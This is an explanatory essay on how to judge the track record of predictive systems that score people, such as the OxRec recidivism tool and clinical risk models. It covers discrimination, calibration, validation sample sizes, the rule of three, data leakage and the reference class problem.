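# How much track record should justify trusting an AI system's predictions about people

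## What does it mean to trust an AI system's prediction about a person?

Predictive AI systems estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, fall ill, repay a loan or do well in a job. Courts, hospitals, lenders and employers use these estimates when deciding whom to detain, examine, refuse or hire. Some of these systems are decades-old statistical formulas and others are recent machine-learning models, but the usual reason for relying on either kind is that it has a good track record. A track record is a set of past predictions that can be compared with what later happened. Statisticians have worked out in some detail how to measure one. It is less clear what the record establishes about the next person, and how good it has to be before a court or a hospital may act on the system's predictions.

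Dutch probation officers must fill in OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, before they give a final judgment of how likely someone is to reoffend. OxRec computes the chance of a new offence within two years from thirteen characteristics, including age, sex and substance misuse. The software then copies the percentage into the probation report, with a label of low, medium or high. Officers used OxRec this way more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms") by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026).

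Suppose the report on one man gives him a 35% risk of reoffending, rated medium. The 35% is closer to a summary of other people than a property of the man. If the tool works as intended, about 35 in every 100 people with his score went on to reoffend. Whether or not he reoffends, the outcome won't show that the number was wrong. In explaining how researchers test such tools, the Inspectorate warns that past data indicate whether the predictions are good in general but guarantee nothing about a specific individual.

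More detail about the man would not remove the difficulty. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives the example of insurers that put a black box in a customer's car to record how the customer drives. The insurer can interpret one driver's data only by comparing it with the data and accidents of other drivers, so a price that looks personal still depends on other people. Choosing the right drivers for the comparison is itself a hard problem.

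### What counts as an AI system

OxRec is a fairly simple statistical model. The weight it gives each characteristic comes from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, analysed with Cox regression, a method from the 1970s for studying survival times. STATIC-99R, which the Dutch service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, is simpler still. It assigns a whole number of points to each answer, and the total determines the risk category. A large language model that reads and ranks résumés is far more complex than either.

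Whether all of these are AI is disputed in the European Union, where the answer has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Inspectorate concluded that OxRec meets this definition because its weights came from data, but that STATIC-99R and two similar points tables do not because people devised their rules. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) find this distinction unconvincing, because the points tables also rest on statistical research and a common type of spam filter that computer scientists call machine learning is about as simple as OxRec's regression. They do see one technical difference between classical regressions and neural networks. In a classical regression, a person decides beforehand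 which characteristics count and how they combine, whereas a neural network can discover by itself that, for example, young suspects with many convictions form a separate group.

Whether a system legally counts as AI matters little when judging its track record. A points table and a neural network both turn facts about a person into a score that one can compare with what later happens, so "AI system" covers the whole range here. What the system learned from matters much more. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes software that applies hand-written rules, imitates earlier human judgments, or learns to predict an outcome. A résumé ranker that imitates recruiters may have an excellent record of agreeing with them but no record of predicting who does the job well. If it produces only a ranking, one can test the order but has no probabilities to check.

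### One thousand people

A hypothetical tool scores 1,000 people for the risk of some outcome, such as a new offence, a disease or a dismissal, and 200 of them later have it. The tool flags the 200 people who score above a chosen threshold. Of those, 100 have the outcome. The tool misses the other 100 people who have it.

| | Have the outcome | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 200 |
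| Not flagged | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the outcome (200 out of 1,000, or 20%). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome (100 out of 200, or 50%). Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flagged (also 100 out of 200, or 50%). The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flagged (100 out of 800, or 12.5%).

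Sensitivity and positive predictive value are equal in this example only because the tool flags exactly as many people as have the outcome. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flagged. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that this measure starts from an outcome nobody knows at the time of the prediction. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome, so it starts from the flag, which is all that a doctor or a judge has at that time.

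The share of correct predictions is a more familiar figure, but it is the least helpful. Out of 1,000 people, the tool is right about 100 it flagged and 700 it did not, or 80%. A rule that flags nobody is also right about 800, so this figure does not distinguish the tool from no tool at all. The rarer the outcome, the higher the share of correct predictions from flagging nobody.

The flag is still informative. Of the 200 people the tool flagged, 100 had the outcome, compared with about 40 expected if 200 people had been picked at random. A flagged person has a 50% chance of the outcome and an unflagged person 12.5%, against 20% for the group as a whole. But nothing in the table distinguishes the 100 correct flags from the 100 false ones. Without any change to the model, lowering the threshold would catch more of the people with the outcome but would usually also produce more false alarms.

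### Ranking people and getting the percentages right

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the scores rank people, regardless of the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the example, 200 people have the outcome and 800 don't, which makes 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs. The flags alone rank 100 × 700 = 70,000 pairs correctly and 100 × 100 = 10,000 incorrectly. The remaining 80,000 are ties, so the AUC is (70,000 + 40,000) / 160,000, or about 0.69. It would be higher if the scores also ranked people correctly within the flagged and unflagged groups.

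According to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a typical model in actual use has an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8. The Inspectorate repeats a common scale that labels this range "reasonable" and 0.6 to 0.7 "limited". But Van Calster and colleagues point out that no AUC, however high, is enough to make a model useful, because the measure doesn't account for the consequences of the model's mistakes.

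Statisticians call this ability to separate people discrimination, a term that here has nothing to do with unfair treatment. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. If the tool gives every flagged person 50% and every unflagged person 12.5%, both numbers match what happened, so the tool is well calibrated on these people. If it gives them 80% and 40% instead, nobody's place in the order changes and AUC stays at 0.69. But the tool now predicts 480 outcomes where 200 occur, and a judge who reads 40% in the report on an unflagged man sees a figure more than three times the observed rate. A tool can also match the overall frequency without separating people at all. If it gives all 1,000 people 20%, it gets the total exactly right but has an AUC of 0.5.

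Something like the first failure happens even with good models. ADNEX estimates the chance, before surgery, that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Van Calster and colleagues report that it ranked risk very well in 894 women who had played no part in its development, with an AUC of 0.91. But its probabilities were, on the whole, too low. They implied about 350 cancers, and there were 434, or 23% more.

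Even a well-calibrated percentage is an average. The 200 people flagged at 50% might consist of 100 whose characteristics go with a risk of 80% and 100 whose characteristics go with a risk of 20%, and the check would give the same result. A stricter standard, called strong calibration, requires predicted and observed risk to match for every combination of characteristics. Van Calster and colleagues consider it unachievable in practice.

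### Where the record comes from

The table of 1,000 people does not show how it was produced, which makes a large difference. A model looks best when it is tested on the same data used to build it, because it can fit chance patterns in a small dataset so closely that it seems nearly perfect. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, tested models this way, using data from a trial of 20,207 patients. They drew samples of different sizes and built a model from each to predict death within 28 days, using four real predictors and ten that were pure noise. A model built on all the data had an AUC of 0.815. In the small samples, models tested on the data used to build them had AUCs ranging from 0.7 to just under 1.

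Internal validation corrects for this by estimating how the model would do on other people from the same population, for instance by building it on nine tenths of the data, testing it on the remaining tenth, and repeating until every tenth has been used for testing. External validation tests the finished model on people from another place, time or source. For example, OxRec had an AUC of 0.75 among Swedish prisoners and 0.68 in a Dutch probation population.

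Testing a model on a region left out of its development is a useful method between testing it on a random split of the same data and testing it on new data. The developers of a British model for patients with acute covid-19 had data on 74,944 people in nine regions. They repeatedly built the model on eight regions and tested it on the ninth, and AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. This is better evidence than a random split, because randomly chosen halves of one dataset resemble each other far more than either resembles the people the model will later be used on.

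External validation is not always a better test than internal validation. Collins and colleagues accept that a model with a large, representative dataset and a proper internal validation may not need an external one straight away, and they warn that an outside sample can mislead if it is small or chosen merely for convenience. They also object to calling a model "validated", since the word suggests permanent approval. Performance varies between hospitals, countries and years, so a validation study supports a claim only about how a model performs in a particular setting.

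### Three degrees of trust

Trusting a prediction can mean different things in practice. An officer or doctor may weigh it against other evidence, such as an interview or an examination. It may be the default, which stands unless a person overrides it. Or it may determine the outcome alone, as when recruitment software rejects an application that no person has read. Job applicants allege roughly this in an American lawsuit against the software company Workday.

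Institutions do not always know which of these they have. Officially, OxRec is one input, and according to the training material it does not replace officers' judgment. But officers who depart from it have to give reasons, the software prompts officers for their final judgment immediately after showing the result, and a training podcast compared the officer's own judgment to tossing a coin. Officers told the Inspectorate that the tool carried as much weight as their own estimate and sometimes decided doubtful cases, which sounds more like a default than one input. Their final judgments matched the tool's result 78% of the time, but this figure proves little, because officers may have deferred to the tool or may have reached the same view without it.

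The relevant track record depends on how much people trust the tool. The table of 1,000 people shows 100 false alarms and 100 misses if the tool decides alone. If a person can overrule it, the relevant record is how well the person and the tool perform together, which may be better or worse and cannot be determined from the tool's own figures. The degree of trust also matters in European law. Bijlsma and colleagues note that the AI Act may prohibit outright a system that predicts crime risk with no final human assessment.

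### What a record has to answer

A track record can support a decision about someone only if the system was really reliable, its record applies to that person, and the record is sufficient for that decision.

Reliability depends on whether a system predicts what its users think it predicts, as well as on the size and honesty of the test. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Holstein and colleagues, 2022) begins with this question. Tools for forecasting reoffending often learn from re-arrests. In the United States, arrest rates differ by race even for some crimes that people of different races commit about equally often. A model can therefore predict arrests well but crime poorly, and anyone who looks only at the arrest figures will not notice.

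A sound track record may still not apply to a particular person. That person may live in a different country or a later decade than the people the system was tested on, or may differ from them in a way the software doesn't record. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an assessor for a state care programme who recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. The entry was correct, but comparing the patient with other people who had "no foot problems" would have been absurd.

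Whether a track record is good enough depends on the consequences of a mistake, not only on statistics. Van Calster and colleagues say it is inappropriate to conclude from good discrimination and calibration that doctors can use a model to guide surgery. *Beyond AUC*, a review written for cancer specialists, likewise calls for evidence that the model brings a net benefit over existing practice. A positive predictive value of 50% may be enough for inviting 200 people to a further medical test, since the 100 unnecessary invitations do little harm. Using the same value to justify keeping 200 people in custody would mean locking up 100 who would not have reoffended.

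## How many past cases does it take to establish reliability?

The hypothetical tool in the table of 1,000 people has a positive predictive value of 50%, because 100 of the 200 people it flagged had the outcome. A second test on another 1,000 people from the same population would probably give a different number, such as 93 or 108, by chance alone. The track record is only an estimate of the tool's reliability, and the estimate gets more precise as the number of cases grows.

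Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the typical gap between the observed rate and the true rate p in a sample of n cases. In about 95% of samples the two rates differ by less than 1.96 standard errors, so the observed rate plus or minus that amount gives a 95% confidence interval. For the 200 flagged people, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 43% to 57%.

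Because n is under a square root, halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cases. Estimating the 50% figure to within 1 percentage point would take about 9,600 flagged people. Since this tool flags one person in five, that means testing about 48,000 people.

Estimates are most uncertain for small groups. Suppose 20 of the 200 flagged people are women under 25, and 10 of those have the outcome. The positive predictive value for young women is again 50%, but it is uncertain by about 22 points either way. A tool that is right about anywhere from three to seven in ten of the young women it flags could produce this result. The overall false positive rate of 12.5% from the same test is uncertain by only about 2 points, because it is based on the 800 people without the outcome.

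### When a tool has made no errors yet

The formula fails when a tool has a perfect record, since an observed error rate of zero gives a standard error of zero. Suppose a tool has rated 300 people safe to release and none of them has committed a violent offence. The true error rate could still be above zero, and one can work out how high it could be before 300 clean cases in a row would be surprising. If the tool errs at rate p and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the upper bound:

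(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 cases without an error, and 0.1% after 3,000. OxRec is used 43,500 times a year, so an error rate of 1% would mean 435 errors a year and a rate of 0.1% about 44. A single error in the 300 cases would raise the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%. These bounds hold only if every error was discovered, which is doubtful when offences go unreported.

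Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations without any disasters to use the rule of three. They took well-known published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel, and calculated how high the risk could still be. It could be as high as 4 in 1,000 operations in the largest series and 120 in 1,000 in the smallest.

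The rule gives a worst case compatible with the data, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against treating such bounds as cautious estimates, because they can distort any later calculation that weighs one risk against another. It recommends combining the clean record with whatever else one knows, such as how often similar tools fail, since "it is better to be candid than conservative." Even claiming to know nothing requires choosing a starting assumption, and two standard ways of representing complete ignorance lead, after 300 clean cases, to average estimated failure rates of about 1 in 300 and 1 in 600. For a new tool with no closely similar ones to compare, though, there may be little else to combine with the record, and 3/n is then a reasonable check on a seller who advertises a perfect record.

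### Rare outcomes

If only 20 of the 10,000 people in a test have the outcome, all the evidence on how well the tool catches such people comes from those 20. If the tool flags 10 of them, its sensitivity is 50%, give or take 22 points. The other 9,980 people help to measure false alarms.

Some published tests have used far fewer outcomes than that. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) describes a score for predicting death after chest surgery that other researchers had tested on 155 patients. Eight died, and the reported AUC was 0.95. Another model was tested on a group in which only one person had the outcome. Its AUC was 1.00, with a confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00. With a single outcome, a perfect AUC means only that the model ranked that person above everyone else.

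To find out how many outcomes are enough, the three statisticians used the records of more than 2 million British patients to measure almost exactly how well six models for heart disease and diabetes performed. They then drew 10,000 random samples at each of twelve sizes, from 5 to 1,000 outcomes, and compared the models' performance in the samples with their performance in the full records. They recommended at least 100 outcomes and ideally 200 or more. Just under half of the validation studies in an earlier review had fewer than 100 outcomes.

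When an outcome is rare, even a modest target for the number of outcomes requires a very large study. *Predicting hypotension, syncope, and fracture risk in patients indicated for antihypertensive treatment* reports that developing a model to predict fainting among people who might take blood pressure drugs required about 8,000 people to reach a target of at least 400 outcomes.

### How researchers now size a validation study

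The 2015 study supported what had become the usual rule for external validation: at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a curve comparing predicted with observed risks. The example of 1,000 people meets both minimums. But the same number of outcomes can measure one model's performance precisely and another's too imprecisely to be useful. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, simulated tests of many hypothetical models and found that precision also depended on how common the outcome was and how widely the predicted risks were spread.

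The current method replaces the rule with a calculation for each model. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, ask researchers to state in advance how common they expect the outcome to be, how well they expect the model to perform and how its predicted risks will be distributed. The researchers then choose how narrow a confidence interval they want for each measure of performance, calculate how many people each interval requires, and recruit the largest number. The starting assumptions usually come from earlier studies of the model, but can come from a pilot study if there are none.

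Two worked examples show how the requirements differ. One is the British covid-19 model whose developers tested it region by region. The other, from Snell and colleagues, is a model for diagnosing blood clots in the deep veins.

| Measure to estimate | Covid-19 model | Blood clot model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 347 people (149 outcomes) | 385 people (85 outcomes) |
| Observed outcomes divided by predicted outcomes | 423 people (182 outcomes) | 1,379 people (302 outcomes) |
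| Calibration slope | 949 people (408 outcomes) | 2,430 people (531 outcomes) |

The calibration slope measures whether the predicted risks are spread out by the right amount. A slope of 1 means they are, and a slope below 1 means the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low, which is common in models built on too little data. The blood clot study would need more people partly because its planners asked for a narrower interval around the slope, 0.2 wide instead of 0.3.

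Deciding what counts as narrow enough requires judgment. For the covid-19 model, Riley and colleagues simulated studies of different sizes, assuming the predictions were perfectly calibrated. With 100 outcomes, the observed risk at a given predicted risk varied by 20 to 25 percentage points between simulated studies. With 408 outcomes, it varied by 5 to 15 points over most of the range. Increasing the number of outcomes to 918 reduced this only to between 5 and 10 points, and they thought the larger study would be hard to justify given its cost.

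A study meant only to test whether a model would improve decisions may need fewer people. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating the sample size from the value of additional data for a decision. For a covid-19 model, this method required considerably fewer people than estimating calibration precisely. This reduction depends on already knowing which decision the model will serve and how bad each kind of error would be.

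Practice has been slow to change. *Development and internal-external validation of a risk prediction model for acute pain*, published in February 2026, still used the rule of 100 to plan the external test of a model for pain after liver cancer treatment. Because a quarter of patients were expected to have moderate to severe pain, the target was at least 400 patients.

### Why percentages need more data than rankings

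In both worked examples, the AUC needed the fewest people because it is a single number calculated from every pair, and the 1,000-person example has 160,000 pairs. Each person appears in many pairs, so the pairs provide much less information than 160,000 separate observations would, but they are still enough to estimate the AUC as 0.69, give or take about 0.04.

Calibration has to be checked at each level of risk. To check a predicted 80%, we have to look at what happens to people with predictions near 80%, and the rest of the sample helps only indirectly. If the tool produced graded scores and we sorted the 1,000 people into ten groups of 100, an observed rate of 50% in one group would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points. High-risk groups, which courts and hospitals are most likely to act on, often have fewer than 100 people.

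The calibration slope summarizes all this in one number, but it is hard to estimate when the predicted risks are close together, just as it is hard to fit a line through bunched points. In simulations by Snell and colleagues where predicted risks hardly differed from person to person, the confidence interval for the slope was more than 1 wide even with about 500 outcomes. With an interval that wide, the spread of the predictions could be badly wrong even if the estimated slope were 1, the ideal value.

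A modest record can show that a tool ranks people fairly well, but it takes a much larger one to show that a figure like the 35% in a probation report is right. The smaller record can be enough for an institution that uses only the ranking, for example to decide whom to interview first, but an institution that reports percentages needs the larger one.

### How many similar people one prediction rests on

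So far this section has considered only chance in the test sample. Chance also affected the tool itself, because its developers had a limited number of people to learn from. With a different sample of the same size, they would have built a slightly different model.

*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) measures how much sample size affects predictions for one person. The researchers built 100 models of ovarian cancer risk in the same way, each from a different random sample of one population, and applied them all to the same 100 new patients. The middle 95% of risk estimates for a single patient spanned, on average, 22 percentage points when each model had learned from 400 patients, and 4 points when each had learned from 10,000. If doctors operated at an estimated risk of 10% or more, an average of 6% of the models built from 400 patients would have disagreed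 with the majority about whether to operate on a given patient. Yet AUC and overall calibration were rather stable at every sample size, so an ordinary validation study would have revealed little of this variation.

Uncertainty in a test result comes from both the model and the test sample, and the model's share depends on the measure. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, separated the two sources for one model and one test sample. The model accounted for 12% of the variance in the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, and 78% of the variance in the calibration slope. In that case, a larger test sample would have done little to reduce the uncertainty in the slope. The model's share matters to anyone asking how strong the evidence behind the predictions is, but someone who wants to know only how this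 exact software performs can treat the model as fixed and ignore that share.

Effective sample size translates this uncertainty into a number of people. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, imagine a group of patients who all have the same recorded characteristics as the person in question. They ask how many of them one would have to observe directly to know the risk as precisely as the model does. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the answer is

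effective sample size = p(1 − p) / variance of the predicted risk

where p is the predicted risk. If a model gives someone a 30% risk with a standard error of 5 points, the effective sample size is 0.3 × 0.7/0.05², or 84. The prediction is as certain as if someone had followed 84 people just like this one and counted the outcomes.

Their clinical example uses 1,214 patients who had had a heart attack, 76 of whom died within 30 days. Only 28 had arrived at hospital in shock, which is dangerously poor circulation that greatly raises the risk of death. In a model based on age and shock, the effective sample size for the patients in shock ranged from 22 to 56. If the model gave one of them a 50% risk of dying, the family might assume from the study's 1,214 patients that this figure was accurate to within about 3 percentage points. With an effective sample size of 28, the margin of error is about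 19 points.

Leaving shock out of the model would raise the effective sample size for patients in shock, because the model would then group them with everyone else of their age. It would also make their predictions worse, since shock matters so much. A more personal prediction is usually based on fewer people, so patients with unusual conditions, who have the most to gain from one, tend to get the least certain predictions.

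The number varies between people mainly because some combinations of characteristics are more common in the data than others. It also rises as the predicted risk approaches 0% or 100%, sometimes exceeding the total number of patients in the study, so it is a measure of uncertainty, not a count of actual people.

The type of model makes an even larger difference. In *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (2025), Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues built five kinds of model using data from the same 23,034 American heart attack patients and tested them on 17,796 patients from other countries. To estimate effective sample size, they simulated 200 new sets of outcomes for each model, rebuilt the model on each set, and recorded how much each patient's prediction changed.

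| Model | AUC in the external test | Median effective sample size | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 2,532 | 12 |
| Elastic net (regression with restrained weights) | 0.82 | 1,930 | 59 |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 0.82 | 353 | 3 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 193 | 2 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.82 | 4 | 1 |

The five models had nearly the same AUC and similar calibration, but half of the random forest's predictions were no more certain than a rate calculated from four people. The researchers ran the random forest on default settings to save computing time, so a carefully tuned one might do better. Their estimates were also somewhat less exact for the three more complex models than for the two regressions. Neither caveat comes close to explaining a gap between 4 and 2,532.

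Calculating an effective sample size also means assuming that the model is correct and includes the characteristics that matter. A patient who is told that a figure is based on a certain number of people of similar age and health might ask, as Thomassen and colleagues put it, "but were any of them women?"

### Why a long record can be weaker than it looks

The formulas for confidence intervals and the rule of three assume that cases are independent. Cases from one hospital or probation office usually are not, because the same staff, procedures and local population affect all of them. The standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per site and ρ is the correlation between cases at the same site. For 3,000 error-free cases from ten sites, 300 at each, with a correlation of only 0.02, the divisor is about 7. That leaves the equivalent of 430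 independent cases and raises the rule of three's upper bound on the error rate from 0.1% to 0.7%. If all 3,000 cases come from one site, no correction can help, because the record contains no data on how sites differ.

Repeated observations of one person provide less information than the same number of observations of different people. *Predicting intradialytic exercise intolerance in maintenance hemodialysis patients* uses 896 records from 128 kidney patients, each observed over seven sessions. Its sample-size calculation called for at least 671 records, but after correction for the repetition, the 896 were equivalent to only 376. The paper treats 376 as enough because it exceeds a different minimum of 300.

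Repeated testing is harder to detect from outside. Suppose a tool's true positive predictive value is 50% and its developer tests it on 20 flagged people. There is about a 6% chance that 14 or more of them will have the outcome, giving an apparent value of at least 70%. If the developer runs ten such tests, the chance that at least one comes out this well is about 45%. A buyer who sees only that test will calculate a correct confidence interval from a misleading number. Collins and colleagues warn that randomly splitting a dataset into training and test sets invites repeated testing, because anyone unhappy with the result can split it again. Developers have similar freedom in how they present results. Many researchers check calibration by sorting people into groups, and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) notes that changing the number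 of groups can hide errors in part of the range.

A seller who picks the site, the period and the measure, and who can withhold disappointing results, has many chances to find a flattering one, even without dishonesty. An independent evaluator who will publish the result whatever it is removes that selection, which is the statistical reason to want one. A seller could achieve much the same by publishing a full test plan beforehand and reporting every result.

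Independent tests are rare, at least in medicine. *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes*, a 2025 review, covers 103 models for women who have had diabetes in pregnancy. Developers had externally validated 12 of them, nine at the same centre in a different period. Independent researchers had validated none. Official approval doesn't guarantee an outside test. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) describes PHREND, certified German software that predicts which drug will work best for a patient with multiple sclerosis. Mansmann and Ön knew of only limited external validation. They and their colleagues had applied its method to French data and obtained similar results, but this supports the method more than the software on sale.

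A record also loses value if test cases leak into the training data, because the model can then reproduce answers it was trained on. Leaks can happen even without obvious copies. If researchers randomly divided 896 sessions from 128 patients into a training and a test set, most patients would have sessions in both, and a flexible model could learn to identify the patient. Information from the future can also leak in. For example, Riley and colleagues note that a model for use before surgery must not rely on anything recorded during or after the operation.

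Testing on more cases does not correct the error caused by leakage, where some test cases were also in the training data. Suppose a model is right about 80% of new people, but 250 of its 1,000 test cases were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score about 85%, with a confidence interval from 83% to 87%, which excludes the true 80%. With 100,000 test cases and the same share of leaks, the interval would still be centered near 85% but would be less than half a point wide.

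## Which group's record applies to one person?

Even a long and honestly reported track record consists of other people's outcomes. To apply it to the man in the probation report, someone has to decide which of those people to compare him with, and that choice can change his percentage more than sampling error does.

Suppose a probation service wants to estimate the risk that a man who has a job and uses drugs will reoffend. It has followed 400 men of his age for two years, and 140 of them (35%) reoffended. Of the 200 who had a job, 40 (20%) reoffended. Of the 200 who used drugs, 90 (45%) reoffended. The service could therefore put his risk at 35%, 20% or 45%, depending on which group it uses, and all three rates are calculated correctly.

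The natural remedy is to compare him only with men who match him on both points. Suppose there are 100 of them and 30 reoffended. But he also lives with his parents, has two previous convictions and left school at sixteen, and each detail shrinks the group. If only eight men match him on all of this and two reoffended, the rate is 25%, with a confidence interval from about 7% to 59%. A complete description would fit only him, and his outcome is still unknown. Effective sample size quantifies this trade-off between a more personal prediction and a better supported one.

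Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group whose observed frequency is used as the probability for one person. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) traces the problem to the logician John Venn, who wrote in 1866 that any individual thing belongs to "an indefinite number of different classes of things." Hans Reichenbach described the same ambiguity in 1949, using the current name.

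In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek distinguished two versions of the problem, which *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) sets out. The epistemic version is the practical question of which group to use. The metaphysical version challenges the belief that each event has one true probability, which is a frequency, because a person who belongs to many groups has many frequencies. Hájek answered that a probability always depends on a description. On his view, nobody can say how likely John Smith is to live to 61, only how likely he is to do so given that he is, for example, a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. If he is right, there may be no such thing as an individual probability, meaning the probability of a one-time outcome for a named person.

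Courts have had to choose a group anyway. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes the case of Charles Shonubi, a toll collector from New Jersey. Officers at Kennedy airport caught him with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. He may have made eight smuggling trips in all, and the sentencing guidelines required an estimate of the total amount he had carried. A government statistician based one on the Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last known trips. Using smugglers caught anywhere, or smugglers living in New Jersey, would have given a different total. Using toll collectors would presumably have given a total near zero.

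Some comparison groups are clearly worse than others. Chang and colleagues also describe how a white woman at a Washington club ordered the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member, to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black, and few of its members were. But all the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not, so anyone who looked at his clothes could have compared him with a much better group, the people not in uniform. The man with a job and a drug habit is a harder case, because both facts are relevant and they support opposite predictions.

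### Accurate models that disagree about the same patient

The choice of characteristics in a medical risk model determines which people a patient is compared with. Stern's main evidence is a 1995 study in which Lemeshow and colleagues applied two models for predicting death in intensive care, Apache II and MPM II, to the same 11,320 patients. The models had similar discrimination and calibration, and their predictions differed by only 1 percentage point on average. But the predictions differed by 10 to 20 points for 19.1% of patients and by more than 20 points for another 19.8%. Apache II uses 12 risk factors and MPM II uses 13, but they share only three: coma, blood oxygen level, and creatinine, which reflects kidney function.

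An example with six patients shows why good overall figures don't prevent this. Three of the six have the outcome. A model sorts them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom have the outcome, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom does. This can be done in nine ways, because the high-risk group can include any two of the three patients with the outcome and any one of the three without it. All nine have identical calibration and discrimination. Yet each patient with the outcome is in the high-risk group in six of the nine versions and in the low-risk group in the rest, and for each patient without it the numbers are reversed.

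Such disagreements can change a patient's treatment. Doctors recommend aspirin to people at high risk of heart disease but not to people at low risk. Chang and colleagues cite a comparison of three validated heart risk scores on a nationally representative population. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used. The three scores rely on similar risk factors, but their developers built them from different datasets.

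Equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions, which computer scientists call predictive multiplicity. Chang and colleagues argue that this is the reference class problem in another form. The 100 ovarian cancer models described earlier gave different predictions because each was trained on a different random sample, and such differences shrink as the samples grow. But two models that use different characteristics can continue to give different predictions however much data each is trained on.

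Stern admits that some of the published comparisons involve models that aren't equally accurate, and all the comparisons are now more than fifteen years old. But the two models in the intensive care study were well matched, and the six-patient argument doesn't depend on any particular model. Stern concludes that such disagreements weaken the case for using risk models to treat one patient, but not the economic case for them, because a hospital allocating resources only needs to be right overall.

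### The dispute over one offender's margin of error

Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) raised a similar worry in forensic psychology. In *Authors' reply*, they pointed out that courts use risk tools built on group data to make life-and-death decisions about individuals, and asked how precise the tools are in individual cases. They had already published an answer in the form of a calculation, which Imrey and Dawid (2015) examine in detail in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*.

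One of the tools was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, or VRAG, which sorts violent offenders into nine categories. Of the 116 offenders in the fifth category, 41 (35%) committed another violent act. A standard formula for the confidence interval of a proportion gives 27% to 44%. To get an interval for a single offender, Hart, Michie and Cooke kept the 35% but replaced 116 in the formula with 1, which gave 3% to 91%. They found similar widths in every category and concluded that a result for one individual was "virtually meaningless."

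They defended the method with a card game. A player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75%. Over 10,000 deals the formula gives an interval of 74% to 76%, and for one deal it gives 12% to 99%. Dawid (2018) replies in *On Individual Risk* that the player's success rate on one deal is either 0% or 100%, which an interval from 12% to 99% doesn't usefully describe. The interval doesn't describe uncertainty about the odds either, since everyone knows what is in a pack of cards.

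Imrey and Dawid have several objections to the calculation. The formula uses the number of people observed and the share who reoffended, but for one person that share can only be 0% or 100%, not 35%. The formula is also inaccurate for very small samples. When the true risk is 20%, a supposed 95% interval based on one person includes the true risk only 80% of the time. Most importantly, the interval estimates the reoffending rate of people in the fifth category, whatever the sample size. A sample smaller than the 116 people observed would give weaker evidence about that rate, and still no evidence about how one member differs from the rest.

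If we see only one outcome per person, no formula can show whether everyone in a group has the same risk. Suppose that 60% of a large group will reoffend. Every member might have a 60% risk, or 60% of them might be certain to reoffend and the others certain not to. If we pick two people at random, the chance that both reoffend is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% in either case. The chance that exactly one does is 48%, and the chance that neither does is 16%. Larger samples don't help, because the probabilities are the same in both cases for a sample of any size.

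Repeated observations of the same people would distinguish them. Doctors can estimate a patient's own risk of migraine or epileptic seizures by counting attacks over many months. A court can't release a man many times to see how often he becomes violent. Dawid notes that even if it could, each new offence might make further ones more likely, so there might be no fixed risk to discover.

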